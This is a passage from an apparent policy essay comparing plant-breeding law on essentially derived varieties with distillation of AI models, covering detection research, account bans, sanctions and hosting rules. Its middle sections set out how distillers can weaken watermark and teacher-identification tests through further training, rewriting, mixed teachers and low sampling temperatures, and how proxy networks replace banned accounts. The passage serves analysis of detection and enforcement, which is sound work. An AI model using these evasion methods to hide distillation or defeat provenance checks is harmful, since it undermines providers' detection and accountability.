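Gene editing has made derivation much quicker. Krieger and colleagues expect it to be an attractive and fast way to add a feature to a fruit or ornamental variety that took decades to breed. Older forms of genetic modification had little effect on these crops because regulatory approval was expensive and companies feared for their reputations. Krieger and colleagues point out that someone who edits a variety usually wants to add something useful, not disguise a copy. But the original breeder can lose the market in either case.

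Cheap genotyping helps both breeders and copiers. A breeder can test every rival variety that reaches the market, while a copier can test thousands of seedlings and keep the few with the right traits and a suitable score. A copier can also learn about a hybrid's secret female parent by genotyping the seed's outer coat, which grows from the mother's tissue.

Reverse breeding recreates a hybrid from new parent lines. Suppose a maize hybrid comes from lines A and B, which match at 30 percent of their markers. A rival uses the hybrid to produce line X, with five of its ten chromosome pairs from A and five from B, and line Y, with the opposite set. X and Y are each only about 65 percent similar to A, so a test of the parent lines would not identify them as derived. But crossing X with Y recreates the original hybrid. The company that bred the original can detect this by comparing the two hybrids,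 though that only helps if it has protected the hybrid as well as its parents.

Smith expected that changing more than a few genes at once would strain the concept of essential derivation so much that UPOV would need a new treaty. UPOV instead changed its guidance in 2023. Under the new guidance, whether a variety is essentially derived depends on the act of derivation, not the number of differences, so adding more edits no longer helps a copier.

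A copier can still lie about the parents, for example by claiming that an edited plant came from a cross. A laboratory can check this claim against the DNA of the named parents. Smith would also treat a lack of accurate pedigree records as proof of guilt, which is harsh on small breeders who have only lost their records. In Britain, a copier could also rely on the mandarin ruling and openly remove one essential characteristic.

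Smith suggests abolishing essential derivation if these problems become unmanageable, and instead making competitors wait before they may breed from a new variety. Earlier proposals put the delay at 3 to 10 years, depending on the crop. Breeders would have no similarity threshold to evade, but those who don't intend to copy would also have to wait.

### Unusual instructions and mixed teachers

Rewriting a teacher's answers, mixing several teachers and training a student further can all weaken the evidence of distillation. Researchers have measured some of these effects while testing their own detection methods.

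Unusual instructions to the teacher cut the accuracy of the reference-model test from 100 to 50 percent, and examples of the student's writing raised it to 75 percent. But Rawat and colleagues tried this on only four students, and the examples only slightly increased the share of comparisons the right teacher won, from 65.9 to 67.1 percent. The improvement may therefore not hold for other students.

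The test was less affected by a change of subject. It stayed accurate when the distiller had used mathematics questions and the tester used programming questions, or the other way round. The gradient test for watermarks, by contrast, detected almost nothing when the tester used the wrong subject.

Rawat and colleagues included one student known to have several teachers, the programming model X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, but left a systematic study of such students to later work. Their test requires one candidate to clearly lead the next, so if a student learned equally from two candidates, neither might lead by enough. Watermark tests avoid this problem because each provider looks only for its own key. But another teacher's answers still reduce the marked share of the training data, and the gradient test did no better than chance when that share was 10 percent or less.

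### Different students, teachers and sampling temperatures

Watermark detection depends heavily on the student model. With the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the gradient test by Chang and colleagues detected 92 percent of the students built on Qwen3-8B-Instruct and 66 percent of those built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It detected 12 percent of those built on SmolLM2-1.7B and none of those built on Gemma-2-2B, but the SmolLM2 students solved only 18 percent of school mathematics problems and the Gemma students only 6 percent.

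Detection also depends on the teacher model. With one student model and four teachers, the test detected every student of Llama-3.1-8B at the same false positive rate, but only 30 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's students. GPT-OSS's students were slightly better at mathematics, so the lower detection rate wasn't because they had learned less. A provider should therefore measure detection for its own model, because another company's results may greatly overstate how well the test would work.

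Sampling temperature also affects detection. At a low temperature, the teacher nearly always picks its most probable token, so the watermark can influence fewer choices. The table shows how many of 100 students each test detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Teacher's temperature | One-token watermark: gradients | One-token watermark: counting | Three-token watermark: gradients | Three-token watermark: counting |
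|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 43 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 16 | 93 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7 | 51 | 2 |

The researchers always prepared the gradient test at a temperature of 1.0, so a provider that knew the distiller's temperature might get better results. A provider could also block low temperatures, but some honest customers use them to get consistent answers.

Some ways of marking text are also stronger than others. In mathematics, at the same teacher accuracy, the antidistillation fingerprint gave a *p*-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-list watermark. Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage in conversation and programming, including when they didn't know the student's design.

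### What happens after distillation

A watermark can remain in a student's weights after it has nearly disappeared from the student's text. Chang and colleagues showed this by training two copies of the same base model, one on marked answers and one on unmarked answers, and comparing the resulting weights. As the two students learned mathematics, their weights changed in much the same way, but the marked student's weights also shifted slightly in a direction that depended on the secret key. Moving the weights slightly back along that direction would erase the watermark, but the direction is hard to find without the key.

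The researchers then altered the distilled students in several ways. The table gives results for the three-token watermark at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Change to the student | Change in school mathematics score (points) | Detected from text | Detected from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | Not given |
| Weights stored at 8-bit precision | −0.7 | 99% | Not given |
| 10 percent of weights removed | +6.6 | 94% | Not given |
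| Weights stored at 4-bit precision (one method) | −25.3 | 25% | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | +0.5 | 93% | 100% |
| Further training on multilingual mathematics | +6.0 | 4% | 100% |
| Further training on general reasoning | +2.4 | 1% | 95% |

Mild compression didn't hide the watermark, and severe compression hid it only by ruining the student. Further training on unmarked examples almost completely hid it from a text-based test, while the student got slightly better at mathematics. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training had a similar effect, leaving a signal in the weights that was hard to find in the text.

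Chang and colleagues argue from their comparison of base models that a distiller can evade the test only by giving up the ability it wanted, but their own results on further training contradict this when the tester has only text. Serious developers usually keep training their models, so the signal could fade from the text even if nobody meant to hide it.

The test on weights requires a copy of the model, and in these experiments the tester also had the exact answers that the student had trained on. A provider that has found the distiller's accounts may have those answers in its records, but an outside investigator usually won't.

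Tests of writing style may hold up better after further training. SCOUT, which compares sentence structure, still identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 public models that other groups had trained further. These models didn't have the same training as Chang's students, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to use both kinds of test.

### Comparing plants and models

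A distilled model is probably cheaper to disguise than a derived plant. A maize breeder has to grow and test many lines over several seasons, and each extra season delays the sale. A developer can train a small student model further in hours or days, and may have planned to do so anyway. Further training costs much more for a leading model, but it also improves the product. None of the experiments involved disguising a model of that size, so the cost is unknown.

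Disguising a copied model is also less likely to destroy what the copier wanted than disguising a copied plant variety. A breeder who removes more of a protected variety's genome risks losing yield. The main exception is a variety valued for one or two simple traits, which a breeder can keep while replacing much of the remaining DNA. In Chang's experiments, the student models that had nearly lost the watermark from their text had gained accuracy.

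A published threshold helps a plant breeder more than it helps a distiller trying to hide a watermark. The breeder can run the published marker panel on every new line and sell only those that score below the threshold. A distiller can do something similar with the reference-model test, because Rawat and colleagues have published their code and the distiller already has the teacher's answers. But it can't measure its own watermark result without the secret key, so it doesn't know how much disguise is enough.

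Stored samples make disguise riskier in both fields, because better tests may later expose it. Seed can last for decades in cold storage, and a line bred to pass a test with 100 markers may fail one with 3,072. Investigators can also keep a model's published weights, or its answers if the model is closed. Chang's gradient test detected far more student models than the older counting test did from the same answers, though a provider must have kept the old teacher model to run it.

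Discovering derivation late is more useful to a plant breeder than to an AI developer. A breeder's right lasts 20 years or more, so the breeder has time to retest a rival's variety and still stop its sale. A distilled model may be obsolete within a year, and by then its maker may have used it to train the next one.

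## Enforcing the rules and what enforcement has achieved

Plant variety offices grant rights, but in most countries the owner has to enforce them. AI companies also do most of the enforcement against distillation themselves, mainly by closing accounts. The American government has accused and threatened Chinese laboratories since April 2026 but doesn't appear to have penalised any of them for distillation.

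### Who enforces plant variety rights

Enforcement usually begins with a licence, in which a nursery agrees to pay a royalty on every tree it sells, keep records and let the breeder inspect them. If the nursery reports 6,000 trees but has sold 10,000, the breeder can claim royalties on the other 4,000 under the contract without needing a DNA test.

Cereal breeders can't inspect every farm, so they use collecting societies. The British Society of Plant Breeders collects royalties on certified seed for its members, and Saatgut-Treuhandverwaltung (STV) does similar work in Germany. Both also collect from farmers who replant grain they have grown themselves. European Union law allows such replanting for wheat, barley, potatoes and some other crops. Small farmers pay nothing, and the rest pay half the ordinary licence fee unless breeders and farmers have agreed on a different amount.

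The society first has to find out which farmers have replanted a protected variety. In *Schulin v. STV* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that a breeder can demand this information from a farmer only if there is some indication that the farmer has used the variety, such as a past purchase of its seed. A similar condition would suit AI. A provider would need some evidence that a developer had queried its model before it could demand the developer's training records.

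Some breeders also share investigators. Vegetable seed companies have the Anti-Infringement Bureau in Brussels, and potato breeders have Breeders Trust. These groups follow up tips, gather evidence and help members prepare cases, which would cost each company much more to do alone.

Customs officers in the European Union can detain a shipment that appears to infringe a plant variety right. The owner of the right applies in advance and explains how to recognise the goods. Once officers detain a shipment, the owner normally has 10 working days to respond, or three if the goods are perishable. The usual response is to start legal proceedings. Officers can't tell one seedless mandarin from another by looking, so the owner needs shipping records or a tip to identify a suspect shipment, and then a fast laboratory test to confirm the variety.

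The owner can ask a court to stop sales and award money. In 2023 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that set a minimum award of four times the licence fee when a farmer repeatedly and intentionally misused saved seed. The court objected that this minimum could exceed the breeder's actual loss.

Infringement lawsuits are rare in Britain, according to NIPC Law, and reliable public figures on infringement rates and recovered royalties are scarce. Awards vary widely. Pioneer won $46.7 million from Holden, while in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a patent case, the US Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $84,456 against an Indiana farmer who had replanted soybeans from a grain elevator. Because so many disputes end privately, neither figure is a good guide to typical losses.

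### Acting against the harvest

A plant variety right applies only in the country or region that granted it. Suppose a breeder holds the right to a fruit tree variety in Britain but not in Peru. A Peruvian grower can plant the variety without permission and ship the fruit to a British supermarket. If the British right covered only seed and cuttings, the breeder could not use it to stop the sale, because nobody propagated the tree in Britain.

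The treaty deals with this by extending the right to harvested material if it came from unauthorised propagation and the owner had no reasonable opportunity to act earlier. In the British mandarin case, Mellor interpreted the second condition in case an appeal court disagreed with him about derivation. The owner of Nadorcott was already suing over Tang Gold in Spain and South Africa, but Mellor held that only its British right counted, so its chances of acting abroad didn't matter. He also held that a reasonable opportunity to "exercise" the right meant a chance to enforce it and prevent the harvest, not just to assert it.

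If Tang Gold had been essentially derived, the owner could therefore have stopped a supermarket from importing more of it and claimed damages or a share of the profits on past sales, even if the supermarket had never grown a tree.

The harvest rule has limits. In another dispute over Nadorcott, the European Court of Justice held in 2019 that fruit does not come from unauthorised use if a nursery multiplied and sold the trees while the application for the right was pending. The treaty also lets each country decide whether to extend the right to products made directly from the harvest, such as juice.

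Australian wheat breeders collect royalties on the harvest even when they know who bought the seed. Growers pay an end-point royalty, often a few dollars, on each tonne they sell, and the grain buyer usually deducts it and passes it on. A grower whose crop fails owes little, and the breeder can collect from a modest number of grain buyers instead of thousands of farms.

### Closing accounts and sharing information

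An AI provider's quickest remedy is to close a distiller's accounts, but this may not work for long. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

Anthropic tightened its checks, but large campaigns continued. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee in which Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude from April to June. In its September report, Anthropic put the number at over 151 million for May to July. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed most of it at first.

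A laboratory that loses access to one provider can turn to another, so providers benefit from sharing what they know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. The Just Security article's author thinks narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful. Company lawyers would still have to examine each exchange, which is slow when a distiller can replace its accounts the same day.

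In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress put this into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, the author's organisation, has asked for the same assurance about distillation. Internet addresses and signs of fraudulent accounts have little to do with prices, so the case for sharing them is strong. An agreement among providers to refuse particular customers would be riskier, because it could look like a boycott.

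As of early December 2026, no American AI company appears to have publicly sued an alleged distiller. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis on the website of the investment firm Variant, discusses a claim by Anthropic only as a hypothetical. A lawsuit might achieve little against a Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States, and it could force the provider to reveal how it detects distillation. Criminal charges against people in China would be just as hard to enforce. The owner of Nadorcott had an easier target in Asda, which has shops in the country where it was sued.

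### Advisories, diplomacy and sanctions

The American government began with warnings. On 24 April, the day after Kratsios's memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The September advisory called the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

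Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 21 July and threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes him as saying the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Anthropic began watermarking the text of new Claude models only in August, so Bessent was probably referring to another company's watermarks or using the word loosely.

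The Commerce Department's Entity List is a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, such as advanced chips, to a company on it. Officials can add a company if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the published evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet this fairly low standard.

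Z.AI's experience suggests that listing alone would not stop distillation. The department listed the company, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Anthropic says Z.AI was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what American exporters may sell to a company, but does little to stop the company from opening accounts under false names. Other listed Chinese technology firms have created new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and some laboratories have trained on American chips in other countries.

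*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had delayed blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid friction with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the listings in 2025, before Anthropic published its account of DeepSeek's distillation. Chinese experts welcomed the delay as "a positive signal", according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

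On 24 November the department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six firms affiliated with a company called Megaspeed to its export blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the decision to the suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records, and American and Singaporean officials had inspected a site. Chips, like seed, are easier to police than model outputs because someone has to ship and store them.

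Blocking sanctions would be much harsher than the Entity List, since they would freeze a company's property in the United States and stop Americans from dealing with the company. Just Security recommends working up to them in stages. The government would first list the laboratories, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and sanction the people who ran the campaigns. It would block the laboratories' property only if distillation continued. At each stage, it would say what the laboratories had to do to have the pressure lifted. China could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to separate.

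H.R. 8283 would authorise both listing and blocking but require neither. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the spending needed at about $35 million through 2031, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closing accounts and checking identities | In use |
| Sharing information between AI companies | In use, but limited by antitrust doubts |
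| Suing an alleged distiller | No public example |
| Official accusations and advisories | Used in April, July and September |
| Diplomatic warnings | Reportedly used in April |
| Entity List, on grounds of distillation | Proposed |
| Blocking sanctions | Threatened in July |
| Licences for large amounts of American computing power abroad | In force since 19 November, aimed at access to chips |
| H.R. 8283 | Proposed |

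### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The main evidence that any of this has slowed Chinese developers is a Reuters report of 26 November, in which an unnamed source partly blamed better safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to a model due that month.

The safeguards had already delayed Z.AI somewhat, and the chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 further. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source told Reuters that the rule could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reports.

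The rule closes a gap in the export controls that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries without importing them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, explains that anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. Such chips were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

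Moonshot is more exposed to the rule than Z.AI because it trains its models on computing power rented abroad, while Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. In that worst case, Kimi K4 would appear around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

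Safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, according to a person familiar with the company. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. The safeguards may therefore protect OpenAI and Anthropic more than they hold Moonshot back. If Moonshot can learn 80 percent as much from the substitutes, it has lost only the other 20 percent, plus the time it took to switch.

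Switching between teacher models makes the least protected leading model especially important. It also strengthens the case for developers to share information, since Google and Meta could use what OpenAI and Anthropic have learned about Moonshot's accounts.

All this evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame American restrictions. But the accounts are plausible, because a developer that had planned its training around answers from another company's model would lose time if those answers became harder to get. Fedasiuk's view that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it fits what has happened so far.

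### The gap between open and closed models

Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones might be a simpler way to judge the restrictions. Many leading Chinese models have published weights, so researchers often compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

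Other estimates are larger. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could together extend the lag to nine months. These figures cover different abilities and periods, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

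Even an exact figure for the gap wouldn't show how much distillation contributes. If Chinese developers would trail by eight months without distillation, and distillation saves them five, the gap is three months. It is also three months if they would trail by four and distillation saves them one.

Changes in the gap are hard to interpret too. If it grew to five months by next summer, either the safeguards or the chip rule, or both, could have caused it. American companies can also widen the gap by releasing a much better model, or narrow it by holding one back. A model released this autumn may also have learned from answers collected in the spring, before the safeguards improved.

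Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has no trouble getting American chips. This could mean that distillation has helped Moonshot a great deal, or just that Moonshot is better at training models or that Amazon was aiming for a cheaper one.

Developers could provide better evidence. H.R. 8283 would require the government to report to Congress on extraction attacks and their consequences, with annual updates for three years. Just Security expects these reports to cover how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which isn't yet clear from the public record. But without access to training records, officials would have much the same difficulty determining this as everyone else.

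### Recalling seed and recalling weights

A court can stop most uses of an infringing plant variety, even years after the copying. Officials can seize seed at a border, a laboratory can match fruit in a shop to trees in an orchard, and a judge can order the grower to destroy the trees. Some plants will go undetected, because anyone with a cutting can grow a rose in a private garden. But a business selling large amounts of fruit needs fields, packing sheds and buyers, all of which are visible.

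Published weights can't be recovered this way. A court can order an American company to delete its copies and take down its download page, but people elsewhere can keep copying the file and running it on their own computers, where no inspector will see it.

If the developer of a student model keeps the weights private and sells access only from its own servers, customers never receive the model, and stopping the service stops the sales. A court order against such a model could therefore work nearly as well as one against an orchard, at least if the developer has assets or customers in the court's territory. A rule enforced through the courts would thus be hardest on companies that kept their models closed, even though open release does more to spread the copied abilities.

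Damages are a more practical remedy for open weights. Someone who published a distilled model could owe damages to the owner of the teacher model, just as Holden owed damages after its maize lines had been on the market for years. But a laboratory that gives its weights away may earn little from them, and collecting from a company abroad would be difficult.

### Hosting as the equivalent of the harvest

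Most businesses that use large models pay a cloud company or model platform to host them, and send requests over the internet. Hosting could therefore be a target for enforcement, much as the mandarins were in Asda. An AI developer that can't stop a laboratory in Beijing from training on its model's answers could still act against companies that sell access to the resulting model in the United States.

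Tracing versions of the student would be easier than proving that it was distilled, because a fine-tuned version starts from the student's weights. Once a court or regulator had found that a model was distilled, a host could compare weights to see whether a customer's model came from it. Hosts could recognise an unaltered copy from its cryptographic hash alone.

A legislator could also borrow the reasonable-opportunity condition. Suppose a provider knew that an identifiable customer was distilling its model and could easily have closed the account, but did nothing for a year because the customer paid well. The provider should not be able to demand money from every company that hosts the student model. But if the provider closed 25,000 accounts and others replaced them within hours, it had no real chance to prevent the training. On Mellor's reading, an opportunity to protest would not count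 as a reasonable opportunity.

Hosts could pay a royalty instead of removing the model. They already count the tokens they process to bill customers, much as a grain buyer weighs each load. At ten cents per million tokens, a host that processed 500 billion tokens a month would owe $50,000 a month. Small users would pay almost nothing. But an army could avoid the royalty by running the model on its own computers.

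An American rule on hosting wouldn't bind a host in Singapore that served customers in Brazil, just as a British plant right doesn't stop anyone from selling a protected variety's fruit in Peru. By one count that Fedasiuk cites, Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, so most of their users may be beyond American control.

Blocking sanctions would also do much of their harm to American companies. Many have built products on Chinese models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that they should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Just Security warns that the sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for firms that had relied on permissive licences. It recommends wind-down periods and general licences to limit the disruption. A company may have spent a year adapting its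 software to one model, so switching could take longer than the single season a supermarket needs to change its mandarin supplier.

Fedasiuk supports sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale but opposes punishing distillation itself. On that view, restricting hosts would be harder to justify, since they haven't deceived anyone. Plant law accepts liability for supermarkets that have deceived no one, but only because the variety's owner already has a right in it, listed in a public register that importers can check. American law gives a model's owner no comparable right in models distilled from it. Congress would have to create that right, and a public register of the models covered, before making hosts liable.

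### China's position on plants and on models

China enforces a rule on essentially derived plant varieties while rejecting American complaints about distillation. It joined UPOV under the 1978 text, which contains no such rule, and later chose to add one to its Seed Law. Chinese officials evidently accept that a company can take too much from a rival's product, even if it uses what it takes to make a new one.

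Accepting this for plants doesn't oblige China to accept the American claims. Its seed rules protect breeders who have obtained a right from the Chinese authorities, and no such right exists for AI models. The rules also let breeders use protected varieties to develop new ones. When Chinese officials call distillation a normal technique, they are defending a similar freedom. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made the same point about Anthropic's accusations and called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (interviewed in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

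The procedures also differ. A Chinese breeder accused of essential derivation can see the test report, challenge it and produce breeding records, whereas American officials could put a laboratory on the Entity List using evidence the laboratory never sees. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing the list to contain Chinese companies. China could object to such a listing without contradicting itself, even if it thought some of the distillation was wrong.

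Its position is weaker on false accounts, because a breeder's freedom to use a competitor's variety does not excuse getting the plants by fraud. The Chinese regulators at the Chengdu meeting seem to have recognised this difference.

The two positions would conflict if China gave its own AI developers rights over models distilled from theirs but denied them to foreign developers. The UPOV treaty forbids its members from discriminating against each other's breeders in this way, but no equivalent treaty covers AI models.
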